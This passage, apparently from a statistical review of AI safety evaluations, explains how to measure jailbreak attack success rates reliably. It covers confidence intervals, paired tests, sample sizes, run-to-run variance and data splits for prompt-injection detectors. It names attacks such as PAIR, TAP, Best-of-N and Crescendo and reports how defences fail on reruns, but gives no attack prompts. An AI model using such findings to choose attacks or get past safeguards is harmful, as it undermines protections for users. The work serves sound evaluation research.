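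Much of the Wald interval's low coverage comes from datasets that are all successes or all failures, where the interval has zero width. When true rates are spread evenly, every count from 0 to n is equally likely, so these datasets make up a share 2/(n + 1) of the total. This is 50% with 3 questions, 18% with 10, 6% with 30 and 2% with 100. Leaving them out would raise the coverage at 100 questions from 92.5% to 94.4%.

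Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, ran a similar simulation with 12 fixed rates between 2% and 98%, seven of them within ten points of either end. This is closer to the situation in safety testing, and the Wald interval did worse:

| Prompts | Wald coverage | Bootstrap coverage | Wilson coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 69% | 69% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 80% | 96% |
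| 50 | 88% | 88% | 95% |
| 80 | 90% | 90% | 96% |
| 100 | 91% | 91% | 95% |

These are averages over the 12 rates. In the worst combination of rate and sample size, the Wald interval contained the true rate 17% of the time and the Wilson interval 91%. Arawjo also drew small random samples from real benchmark results, treating the full benchmark's score as the true value. The Wald interval did better there, with coverage rising from 85% at 15 items to 95% at 100.

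In the main experiment supporting the Bayesian interval, Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes, which guarantees correct coverage on average. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025), a review, qualifies their advice by saying that the intervals cover well when the analyst can specify a suitable prior. Bowyer and colleagues also tested mismatched priors, and coverage generally stayed at least as good as the Wald interval's. But in Arawjo's simulation, the Bayesian interval's worst coverage was 81%. A uniform prior pulls the estimate towards 50%, so with ten prompts and a true rate of 2%, a single success gives an interval entirely above 2%. The Wilson interval is the safer default for a single low success rate.

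### Clustered prompts

Bowyer and colleagues also simulated questions that come in groups, each with its own success probability scattered around the overall rate. Intervals that ignored the groups failed, including Wilson and Clopper-Pearson. The clustered standard error also failed when the datasets were small, because it still relies on a normal approximation and the correlation within groups must be estimated from only a few groups.

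Only a Bayesian model that includes the groups had correct coverage across sample sizes. It draws 10,000 pairs of candidate values for the overall rate and how similar the groups are. It then weights each pair by how well it predicts the observed number of successes in every group, and takes the interval from the weighted rates. The simulated data again came from the model's own assumptions.

In a jailbreak test, where the groups are prompts or templates, the number of groups matters more than the number of responses. A hundred prompts with five responses each make 100 groups, and at a rate of 35% the clustered standard error should be adequate. If those prompts are built from five templates, however, there are only five groups.

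Survey statisticians often use a simpler workaround: they divide the number of responses by the design effect and use the result as the sample size in the Wilson formula. In the worked case, where 500 responses are worth about 136 independent ones, this gives 27% to 43%, the same as the clustered interval. The workaround is better at low rates, where the clustered interval shrinks toward zero width. Arawjo's software includes versions of the Wilson interval for repeated runs, but the paper leaves their validation to later work.

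### Whether to rely on the central limit theorem

Miller recommends computing standard errors from the central limit theorem and multiplying by 1.96 for a 95% confidence interval. Bowyer and colleagues accept this for benchmarks with thousands of questions but advise against it below a few hundred. The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest, since Miller's recommendation is conditional on "a large number of questions". In Miller's worked example of planning a comparison, detecting a three-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller therefore advises that new tests have at least 1,000 questions, many more than most jailbreak test sets have.

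The approximation needs a reasonable number of both successes and failures, not just enough prompts. With 75 successes in 150 prompts, the Wald and Wilson limits differ by only 0.1 percentage points, so at that rate Miller's formula is harmless even with well under "a few hundred" prompts. With 0 successes in 500, the Wald interval has zero width although the true rate could be 0.6%, so the warning from Bowyer and colleagues applies even above their threshold. They decline to name an exact cut-off and argue that it is simpler to use a method that works at any sample size. For a single rate this is hard to dispute, because the Wilson interval takes one line of code and performs no worse than the Wald interval with large samples.

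The criticism doesn't affect Miller's other recommendations. At any sample size, variance can be split into prompt and response components, and comparing two models prompt by prompt is still better. Researchers rely on the approximation only when they turn the standard error into an interval or a test.

### Comparing two attacks

Two attacks can have significantly different success rates even when their error bars overlap, so the common practice of checking for overlap can miss a difference. Suppose attack A succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts (50%) and attack B on 93 of a different 150 (62%). The Wilson intervals are 42% to 58% and 54% to 69%, which overlap. But the difference of 12 points has a standard error of 5.7 points, and a test gives a p-value of 0.04, which is significant at the usual level.

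Checking whether two 95% confidence intervals overlap is too strict a test for a difference between rates, because it adds the two margins of error together. If both rates have the same standard error, their intervals separate only when the gap between the rates exceeds 3.9 standard errors. The standard error of the difference between independent rates is only √2 times that of one rate, so a gap of 2.8 standard errors is enough for significance at the 5% level. Separate intervals therefore indicate a difference, but rates with overlapping intervals may also differ significantly.

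When both attacks face the same prompts, the usual paired analysis for yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test. Suppose each attack gets one attempt at the same 100 prompts:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 45 | 5 |
| **A fails** | 15 | 35 |

Attack A succeeds on 50% of the prompts and attack B on 60%. The 80 prompts on which both succeed or both fail are left out of the test because they don't distinguish the attacks. Of the other 20, B alone succeeds on 15 and A alone on 5. If the attacks were equally strong, these 20 results would be like tosses of a fair coin, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would have a probability of 0.041. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the exact split observed, gives 0.027. Treating the two rates as independent gives about 0.16 and fails to detect the difference.

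The gain from pairing depends on the attacks breaking mostly the same prompts. If their successes were unrelated, about 30 prompts would be broken by both, 20 by A alone, 30 by B alone and 20 by neither, and pairing would have no advantage.

An interval for the difference is more useful than a p-value alone. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired comparisons with correlated outcomes and found that every non-Bayesian method they tried fell short of its stated coverage in small samples. They recommend a Bayesian model of the two rates and their correlation. Bayesian and bell-curve intervals performed similarly when the two models were equally good, but the Bayesian ones performed better as the true gap widened.

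Arawjo tested a wider range of methods and prefers the Bonett-Price interval, which Bowyer and colleagues had not included. This interval adds one imaginary prompt to each of the two cells that count prompts on which only one attack succeeded, then applies the ordinary paired formula. In the example, it gives a difference of 1 to 19 points. Its coverage never fell below 90% in any of Arawjo's scenarios, while the Bayesian method deteriorated beyond about 125 items. Arawjo pairs it with the mid-p McNemar test, partly because the two rarely give conflicting results about significance.

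McNemar's test needs one outcome per prompt and attack. With several responses each, the researcher can use paired differences instead.

### How many prompts a comparison needs

Telling a 50% attack from a 60% attack takes more prompts than most jailbreak benchmarks contain. With separate sets of prompts and one response each, the variances of a single outcome are 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level, Miller's formula with no correlation between the attacks gives:

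n = 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.10² ≈ 385 prompts per group

With 100 prompts per group, the chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two attacks is about 30%, and with 50 it is 17%. A non-significant result from a test this small is therefore weak evidence that the attacks are equally strong.

Shared prompts reduce the requirement by an amount that depends on how often the attacks disagree. If D is the share of prompts on which exactly one of them succeeds, the variance of the paired difference is D − 0.10², and the formula gives:

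| Prompts on which the outcomes differ | Shared prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (B breaks everything A breaks, and more) | 71 |
| 20% (the example above) | 150 |
| 30% | 228 |
| 50% (successes unrelated) | 385 |

Pairing saves work even in the last row, because one list of 385 prompts serves both attacks. Two variants of the same attack will usually be near the top of the table, and two unrelated attacks nearer the bottom. A researcher can estimate D with a small pilot before committing to a full test.

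### GuidedBench's case for 200 prompts

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use a bootstrap to justify the size of *GuidedBench*, their benchmark of 200 harmful questions. They resampled their results at sizes from 10 to 200 questions, 1,000 times at each size, and measured the width of the 95% interval for each jailbreak method's success rate. The average width fell steeply up to about 100 questions and more slowly after that, reaching 6.2 points at 200. They conclude that 200 is a good compromise between precision and the amount of computing needed.

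This is the full width, from one limit to the other. For a yes-or-no outcome near 50%, the width at 200 prompts is about 14 percentage points, more than twice as wide. Two features of GuidedBench probably explain most of the difference.

The ten methods' average success rates range from 0.4% to 29% on the main set of questions, and a yes-or-no outcome varies less at these rates than at 50%. Applying the Wald formula to those ten averages at n = 200 gives a mean interval width of about 8.3 points.

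GuidedBench also gives partial credit. Each question has a checklist of what a useful harmful answer would contain, averaging 4.3 items, and the score is the share of those items present in the response. For a given average, partial scores vary less than all-or-nothing scores, because a half-successful answer lies closer to the average than a 0 or a 1 does. This could plausibly bring 8.3 down to 6.2. Averaging scores over the models under attack before the resampling would narrow the intervals further, but the paper does not report whether this was done.

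The 6.2-point figure therefore does not carry over to a benchmark that scores each prompt as a success or failure. The left end of the curve is also unreliable, because the bootstrap understates uncertainty in small samples. If a method scores zero on all ten questions in a sample, every resample of those ten also gives zero, so the estimated uncertainty is zero.

Huang and colleagues also say that gaps between methods typically exceed 10 points, which would give their benchmark more than 90% power in pairwise comparisons. Their results only partly support this, since 22 of the 45 pairs among the ten averages differ by more than 10 points, and no two neighbours in the ranking do. If the average interval width is typical, an unpaired comparison would detect a 3-point gap only about a quarter of the time. The benchmark can separate strong attacks from weak ones, but it cannot reliably rank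 attacks with similar scores without paired comparisons.

### Tables with many attacks and models

Testing at the 5% significance level produces about one false alarm in every 20 comparisons between equally strong attacks, and large results tables contain far more than 20 comparisons. GuidedBench's main table covers ten attacks on two open models and six of those attacks on three closed ones, which gives 38 success rates and 135 pairs of attacks on the same model. If all the attacks were equally strong, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce about seven "significant" differences.

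Ten attacks on one model give 45 pairwise comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁵, or 90%. The true chance is somewhat lower because each attack appears in nine comparisons and all the comparisons use the same prompts.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons and so requires a p-value below 0.0011 for each of the 45. The Šidák correction uses a threshold of 1 − 0.95^(1/45), which is almost the same. Arawjo recommends Šidák for intervals that should all be correct at once. In simulations with 3 to 20 conditions, its intervals were all correct at least 95% of the time on average, and 90% in the worst scenario. For p-values, Arawjo recommends methods that use the links between comparisons and so miss fewer real differences. One of these, the Romano-Wolf procedure,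 estimates the correlations between comparisons by resampling and needs at least 30 prompts.

Correcting for 45 comparisons raises the multiplier for each interval from 1.96 to about 3.25. Telling a 50% rate from a 60% rate with separate prompts then takes about 820 prompts per group instead of 385. A researcher can avoid much of this increase by naming a few comparisons before the test, such as the new attack against the best existing one, and correcting only for those.

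Picking the highest number from a table biases the result upward, even without a significance test. Suppose ten attacks all have a true success rate of 50% and a researcher tests each on its own 100 prompts. The best of the ten will score about 58% on average, by luck. The same happens when a researcher tries ten configurations of one attack and reports the best. Testing all ten on the same prompts reduces the bias, because an easy or hard set of prompts then raises or lowers all the scores together. Retesting the winner on prompts that were not used to select it removes the bias.

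## Repeat-run experiments: how much the result moves when the same test is run again

The formulas above show how each kind of variation affects a success rate, but only experiments can show how large each kind is. Researchers have repeated safety tests with new responses, new judge verdicts, new attack runs and newly trained models. The overall success rate usually moves by a few percentage points between repeats, while the set of prompts that jailbreak the model changes much more.

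### New responses to the same prompts

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model responded to every request five times at each of four temperatures, giving 70,080 responses. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. A request "flips" if its label changes at least once. These figures come from the revised paper of October 2026.

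| Model | Prompts that flip at temperature 0 | At temperature 1 | Over all 20 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The requests had no jailbreak added, so these figures measure the stability of refusals, not of an attack's success. An attack could make the labels less stable by turning firm refusals into borderline cases, or more stable by making the model comply reliably with most prompts. Larsen also found much of the instability in requests for copyrighted text, where models seem to lack a clear tendency to refuse or comply.

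An ASR needs only two labels, so partial compliance has to be counted as either refusal or compliance. Counting it as refusal removes the flips between refusal and partial compliance and lowers the average flip rate over 20 responses from 24.9% to 11.4%, while counting it as compliance lowers the rate to 17.8%. Flip rates also rise with the number of responses per prompt. A prompt that succeeds 10% of the time has a 41% chance of flipping within five responses and an 88% chance within 20, so flip rates are not comparable between studies that used different numbers of responses.

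Larsen then measured how often a single test gives the same label as the majority of all five responses at a given temperature. This analysis covers only Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| Temperature | One response per prompt | Three responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1 | 90.3% | 94.8% |

These percentages are too high because each response was counted in the majority it was compared with. If a prompt succeeds half the time, a single response matches the majority of five responses that include it 69% of the time, but matches the majority of five new responses only 50% of the time.

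The revised paper recommends one response per prompt at temperature zero, three at low temperatures and more at high ones, although its conclusion still recommends at least three at every temperature. Larsen says that at temperatures of 0.7 and above, all five seeds are needed for agreement above 97%. But five responses always agree with their own majority, so the data cannot show that five are enough.

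### Why the average moves less than the labels

In the worked case from the theory section, 30 of 100 prompts succeed half the time and the other 70 never change. With five responses each, about 28 of the 30 borderline prompts will show at least one success and one failure, so 28% of all prompts flip. The ASR's standard deviation across passes is only 2.7 points, because about half the borderline prompts succeed on any pass and changes from failure to success mostly offset changes from success to failure.

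Flips offset each other more completely when there are more prompts. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest flip rate in Larsen's results at temperature one, 23.6%. If every one of those prompts split three to two, the most even split possible with five responses, each would have an estimated variance of 0.6 × 0.4 × 5/4 = 0.30, and the average within-prompt variance across all 876 prompts would be 0.236 × 0.30 = 0.071. The standard deviation of the success rate between seeds would then be √(0.071/876), or 0.9 percentage points. The real figure would be lower if any of the prompts split four to one.

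Changes in individual results don't cancel out when a stricter judge or a different training run shifts many of them in the same direction. Results for individual prompts can also vary when the average is stable, so a developer cannot rely on a single run to identify which requests need fixing, even if its overall rate is accurate.

### Why temperature zero is not fully repeatable

At temperature zero the seed has nothing to control, so the flips that Larsen recorded there must come from the hardware or the judge.

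Hardware adds variation through the rounding described earlier, which makes a model's scores depend very slightly on the order in which numbers are added. Servers process several requests together in a batch. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that fast software chooses the order of addition according to the shape of the calculation, which depends on the batch. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a different order can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that token.

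A prompt can get the same answer every time it is run in the same batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) attributes much of the variation that users see to requests landing in different batches on shared servers. In a small demonstration, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compares Qwen3-8B's response to a prompt processed alone with its responses to the same prompt in four different batches. The response was unchanged in three of the batches. In the fourth, which contained eight identical prompts, it differed from the 58th token onwards.

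Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested how much benchmark scores can change when four models run at temperature zero under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With the 16-bit numbers that most systems use, one model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.2 points across the 12 settings. That model reasons at length before answering, which gives small numerical differences more chances to change the answer, and the competition has only 30 questions. On a test with 500 problems, the standard deviations for the four models were between 0.8 and 1.6 points. With more precise 32-bit numbers, almost all the variation disappeared.

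When a safety test is repeated, the wording of the responses changes far more often than the label. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same text all five times for 73.4% of Larsen's prompts, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 17.6%. Yet Qwen's label changed on only 9.2% of prompts, and some of those changes came from the judge, which ran at a temperature of one. On nine of the 81 prompts where Qwen's label changed, the five responses were identical, so the judge alone caused the change. The judge probably caused others too, since its randomness could also have changed the label when the responses differed slightly.

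Other studies found similar variation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, reran 700 jailbreak prompts at temperature zero and got a different response for 6.3% of them. When the two responses differed, they typically matched for the first 448 characters. Monteuuis and colleagues used harmless prompts because the provider's terms ruled out jailbreaks. They sent 20 prompts ten times each to two commercial models at temperature zero, and report exact-match rates of 98.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

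Five repeats at temperature zero are therefore hard to interpret. They may agree perfectly on one machine with identical batches, while another laboratory gets a different result from the same model. The spread measures differences in computing conditions that the evaluator usually did not choose and may not know. Beyer and colleagues also object that deployed chatbots do not normally use temperature zero, a problem that remains even if the result is perfectly repeatable. Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling at a higher temperature with several runs, or using 32-bit arithmetic if the budget allows only a single run at zero.

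### New verdicts on the same responses

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The attacks were PAIR; TAP, which extends PAIR's search by exploring several branches; Best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request; and Crescendo, which approaches the request over several turns of conversation. They judged the results with two versions of Llama Guard, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe.

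The researchers asked the judge for up to ten verdicts and counted a prompt as broken only if every verdict was "harmful" (the all-of-K rule, discussed in a later section). Using ten verdicts instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations of attack, model and judge they compared. For example, PAIR's success rate fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge at temperature zero, the ten verdicts were always the same, so the rate did not fall.

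The paper is inconsistent about whether a higher judge temperature raises or lowers the success rate. The introduction says that raising the temperature from zero to one "inflates" the single-verdict success rate by up to 54 points. The results section says that it "collapses" the rate by 15 to 54 points, with the largest drop for Crescendo, from 86% to 32% under the ten-verdict rule.

The ten-verdict rule should produce a fall in ASR, because a response that the judge calls harmful 90% of the time passes ten verdicts in a row only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). With a single verdict, a higher temperature can move the rate either way. At temperature zero the judge always gives its more likely label, so a response with a 60% chance of being called harmful always counts as a success, while at temperature one it counts 60% of the time. A response with a 40% chance never counts at temperature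 zero and counts 40% of the time at temperature one. The 54-point figure is therefore a poor guide to how far judge noise moves an ordinary single-verdict ASR.

Alotaibi and Ahmed provide a better guide for that purpose. They sent each response to the same judge twice at temperature zero, and the two labels differed in 4.7% of 6,474 pairs. On a test with 100 prompts, that much disagreement gives the success rate a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. The judge was not Llama Guard, so the figure may not carry over. Averaging several verdicts would reduce the standard deviation further, and Alotaibi and Ahmed used the majority of five.

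### New runs of the same attack

Monteuuis and colleagues also ran each attack's search with five seeds. For most configurations, the highest and lowest success rates were at most 20 points apart. The widest gap was 50 points, for Best-of-N with the larger judge and the ten-verdict rule.

These large gaps come from a comparison that used only ten prompts, so each prompt is worth ten points. In the worked case, where the within-prompt variance is 0.075, ten prompts would give a standard deviation of √(0.075/10), or 8.7 points. The gap between the highest and lowest of five results from a bell curve is 2.3 standard deviations on average, or 20 points here. Chance alone would therefore produce a gap as wide as most of those in the study. With 100 prompts, that gap would be about six points.

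The attacks ranked in the same order across seeds, so Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that a paper comparing attacks need not report the seed. For an absolute success rate, they advise averaging over at least three seeds. Ten prompts are weak evidence for either recommendation, because at a success rate of 50% the Wilson interval runs from 24% to 76%.

The error bars reported in *The Great Pretender* are much narrower than that. Its appendix counts 1,000 prompts with five seeds each as 5,000 independent trials. The figure of 1,000 is puzzling because the stated source of the prompts is a subset of JailbreakBench, which has only 100 harmful requests.

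The seed also affects the judge inside the search. Changing that judge's temperature usually changed the final success rate by no more than eight points, but by up to 30 for Best-of-N with the larger judge. In that case, a noisy judge accepts weak candidates that later fail the test.

#### Which prompts break from run to run

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested an attack on Vicuna, with no defence in place, using all 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. They ran it three times, each time with a new seed. The attack builds a prompt for each request by recombining sentences over many generations and keeping the best candidates. On average, it succeeded on 74% of the requests.

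They then compared the runs prompt by prompt. A correlation of 1 means that two runs broke exactly the same prompts, and 0 means that they overlapped no more than expected by chance. The three pairs of runs had correlations of 0.66, 0.64 and 0.56, an average of 0.62. If two runs each break 74 prompts, a correlation of 0.62 means that they share about 67 of them and differ on about 15 prompts, even though their success rates are the same.

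This correlation also estimates the share of the variance that lies between prompts. With a success rate of 74%, the total variance of one outcome is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.192. About 62% of that, or 0.119, lies between prompts, and the remaining 0.073 lies between runs of the same prompt. The run-to-run standard deviation of the success rate for these 100 prompts is then √(0.073/100), or 2.7 percentage points.

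Most of this noise comes from the attack's search. Alotaibi and Ahmed split their repeated verdicts on the same responses into two groups and took the majority verdict in each. The two sets of majority verdicts correlated at 0.93, compared with 0.62 for separate runs.

The paper's 95% interval for the success rate, 69% to 79%, treats the three runs as 300 independent attempts. Allowing for the correlation between runs, the interval for similar new prompts is about 67% to 81%.

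Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested a less successful attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt, much as PAIR does. It broke 22% of the prompts, and which prompts it broke varied more between runs, with an average correlation of 0.30. At that correlation, two runs that each break 22 of 100 prompts would have only about ten in common.

#### A conclusion that the third run overturned

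Alotaibi and Ahmed measured these correlations to find out whether different defences fail on the same requests. If two defences share a weakness, the prompts that get past them should match more closely than those from two runs of the attack with no defence. They therefore used the agreement between undefended runs as the baseline.

On a second model, Llama-2, the first two undefended runs had a correlation of 0.50. None of the 21 pairs of defences had a higher correlation, which suggested that no pair shared a weakness beyond what the attack itself would produce. The third run had correlations of only 0.24 and 0.17 with the first two, which lowered the average baseline to 0.30, and eight pairs of defences exceeded this average. Because the three baseline values varied so much, Alotaibi and Ahmed drew no conclusion for this model.

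The attack broke only about 15 of the 100 prompts on Llama-2, so a few prompts could change the correlation a great deal. If two runs each break 15 prompts, the correlation is 0.53 when they share nine of them and 0.22 when they share five, though the success rate is 15% either way. Two or three runs may be enough to estimate the average success rate reasonably well but far too few to support a claim about which prompts break.

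### Newly trained models

The experiments so far tested finished models. When researchers train the model themselves, the training seed adds variation that new responses cannot reveal.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied how much safety results vary when fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller dataset) is repeated. They fine-tuned small Llama and Mistral models on ordinary, harmless questions and answers, because earlier work had shown that even this can weaken refusals. They repeated each training run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data, for 150 saved models in total. They tested these on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, and defined the harmfulness score as the share of requests that the model fulfilled.

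The largest gap was for a Llama model after four passes through one dataset, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, despite identical data and training settings. Chance variation in the model's responses is unlikely to explain the whole gap. With 440 shared prompts and a score near 0.78, that variation would produce a standard deviation of at most 2.0 points, so five results would typically span less than five points, rather than the nine observed.

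The nine-point gap, however, is the widest in the main comparison, which covered 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of passes, each tested at two temperatures. The typical gap was smaller. Fraser and colleagues also found that their main result held for every seed they tried, with fine-tuning on these datasets always raising harmfulness substantially above that of the original model.

The effect of temperature was smaller and less certain. The fine-tuned Llama models were more harmful on average at a temperature of 0.7, which Fraser and colleagues consider more realistic, than at zero. But the ranges over seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who had trained only one model might have concluded the opposite. The Mistral models showed no clear effect of temperature. These results all come from plain requests to small models, so the size of the seed effect may differ for jailbreaks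 or larger models.

#### Which part of the training to repeat

Changing the fine-tuning seed does not affect pretraining, the earlier and much longer stage in which a model learns from a very large collection of text. Chang and colleagues could separate the effects of the two stages because they ran the same safety training twice, separately, on the model from each of 75 pretraining runs, which gave them 150 models.

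Repeating the safety training hardly changed which jailbreaks worked. After a correction for noise in the responses, the rates at which each prompt jailbroke the original and retrained models had a correlation of 0.98. For models from different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.81. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs when only the safety training changed, and in 27% when the pretraining run changed.

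The models' overall rates followed a different pattern. Chang and colleagues attribute 49% of the variance to the choice of training data, 32% to the pretraining run and 19% to the order of examples in the safety training. Repeating only the safety training on a given dataset would therefore capture a little over a third of the run-to-run variance (19 parts out of 51). These shares are rough estimates, with a 95% interval of 16% to 59% for the pretraining run. The models have only a billion parameters, but few researchers could repeat pretraining at a larger scale.

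#### When the worst rerun matters most

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original tests of two then-new defences with five random seeds. Both defences were meant to keep a model's safeguards in place even after an attacker trains the model further. The published results fell within the range of the five reruns, so they were accurate as single measurements. They could still mislead, because in several settings the worst rerun left the model almost as harmful as one with no defence. The original code for one of the defences had turned off random data shuffling, so repeating the test would always have given the same reassuring result.

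An average can hide the worst run. If four runs end with a success rate of 10% and the fifth ends with 80%, the mean is 24%, which describes none of the five. An attacker who can repeat the training will keep the run that reached 80%. Five runs may also miss the worst case, because a sixth has a one-in-six chance of being worse than all of them.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a later conference paper (2026), reports that simpler attacks raised success rates against defences of this kind from under 10% to between 16% and 97%.

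### Three, five or more repeats

The studies used different numbers of prompts, so their results are hard to compare directly. The table below converts their published figures into the approximate standard deviation of the success rate across repeated runs on the same 100 prompts. For studies that give only a range over five seeds, the calculation divides the range by 2.3 to estimate the standard deviation.

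| What is new in each repeat | Study | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict, temperature 0 | Alotaibi and Ahmed | 1.5 points |
| Response, temperature 1 | Larsen, Llama 3.1 8B | at most 2.7 points |
| Attack run | Alotaibi and Ahmed, first attack on Vicuna | 2.7 points |
| Attack run | Monteuuis and colleagues, most configurations | at most 2.7 points |
| Fine-tuning run | Fraser and colleagues, most extreme case | 3.9 points (on 440 prompts) |

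The figures for attack runs already include some noise from responses and verdicts, so the rows can't be added to get a total. One training run affects every prompt, so in a test with 1,000 prompts the fine-tuning figure could stay above three points while the others fall below one.

Three repeats give most of the benefit of averaging over attack runs. The next table uses the variances from Alotaibi and Ahmed's first attack, with 100 prompts and a success rate of 74%. The last column covers a different task, detecting a failure that occurs in one run out of five, such as a defence collapsing during training.

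| Runs | Standard error, same prompts | Standard error, similar new prompts | Chance of missing a one-in-five failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 points | 4.4 points | 80% |
| 3 | 1.6 points | 3.8 points | 51% |
| 5 | 1.2 points | 3.7 points | 33% |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 3.6 points | 11% |

Going from five runs to ten barely reduces the standard error for claims about new prompts, and no number of runs can bring it below 3.5 points. For claims about the same 100 prompts, extra runs keep reducing the error, though slowly.

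Three runs are too few to estimate the spread well. If results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the observed value to more than six times it. The upper limit falls to 2.9 times the observed value after five runs and 1.8 times after ten. Nearly equal scores from three fine-tuned models are therefore weak evidence that the training seed does not matter.

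Repeats at temperature zero can also make individual prompts look safer than they are. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) sampled three responses per prompt at temperature zero and found no failures on a large majority of prompts for several models. But a prompt that fails one time in five at a normal temperature would also often produce three responses without a failure. Deciding whether a particular prompt is safe takes many more responses per prompt than estimating the average failure rate, and those responses should be sampled at the temperature users will encounter.

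For trained defences, each repeat means training another model, which is why many papers report only one run. Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to remember that the same budget covers either one run on each of five models or five runs on one model. Single runs on several models show whether an effect appears across them, but a claim that one defence is a few points safer than another needs repeated runs.

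## Experiments that change the prompts or the data split

Rerunning an attack or a training run uses the same list of prompts. To see how much a result depends on that list, researchers have to change it or split it differently between training and testing. They commonly do this in four ways.

| Procedure | What changes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Draw a random subset of a benchmark | Which of the benchmark's prompts the test uses | How close does a cheaper test come to the full benchmark's score? |
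| Bootstrap the prompts | The whole list, redrawn at its original size with replacement | How much would the score vary over other lists drawn the same way? |
| Repeat a random train/test split | Which prompts serve for training and which for testing | How well does the method work on new prompts of a familiar kind? |
| Hold out a whole group | Which harm category, attack type or dataset is missing from training | How well does the method work on an unfamiliar kind of prompt? |

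If a test uses a random subset of m of a benchmark's N prompts, the usual variance of the score is multiplied by 1 − m/N, which reaches zero when the subset is the whole benchmark. Suppose an attack always succeeds on the same half of AdvBench's 520 prompts. Its score on 50 random prompts has a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. If two teams independently draw 50 prompts each, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 9.5 points.

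Published subsets are often fixed lists rather than random draws. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on 50 AdvBench requests. Their list came from earlier work on PAIR and leaves out duplicates and near-duplicates. Giving every attack the same 50 requests removes the disagreement between draws, but the result no longer estimates the score on all 520 AdvBench requests.

*Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) used the bootstrap in its tests of detectors, which are classifiers that label an input as malicious or harmless before the main model receives it. Each set of attacks had between 60 and 396 prompts. Biswas resampled each set 1,000 times and took the middle 95% of the resulting miss rates as the interval. GuidedBench also used the bootstrap to estimate how precision improves with the size of the prompt set. The bootstrap cannot account for kinds of attack missing from the list, because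 it only reuses prompts already there. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tested jailbreak detectors on 12 families of attack, gives this as a limitation of its own intervals.

The usual way to repeat a train/test split is cross-validation. *Gate AI* (2026) describes a five-fold version on 12,111 prompts from 16 public benchmarks. The procedure splits the data into five parts, trains the detector on four (about 9,700 prompts) and tests it on the fifth (about 2,400), then repeats this until each part has been the test set.

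In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a detector on 4,212 prompts and tested it on 1,229 prompts that included three types of attack held out of training.

### When an evaluation needs a split

Anything that learns from prompts, such as a detector or a safety-trained model, needs a data split, although a hand-written template does not. Most of the evidence on splits concerns detectors. Many of these detect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model is processing, such as an email. Detectors are scored by accuracy rather than attack success rate, but the same splitting mistakes can inflate both.

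Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used separate sets of prompts for training and testing. They applied 35 attacks to 300 harmful requests, for 10,800 attempts in all. They trained probes, small classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to predict which of these attempts would succeed. They used the probes to build a new attack that alters the internal activity directly, and measured its success rate on 100 plain requests from a separate collection.

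Test prompts can also end up in training data by accident, which is called leakage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports a check of one safety-training dataset for overlap with three test sets. The overlap was 2 of 520 prompts for AdvBench, 3 of 200 for the unsafe part of XSTest, and 196 of 1,000 for BeaverTails, including 185 exact copies. The paper excludes the 196 overlapping prompts from its BeaverTails results. If they had been included, a model that refused all 196 and complied with 20% of the rest would have had a measured compliance rate of 16%.

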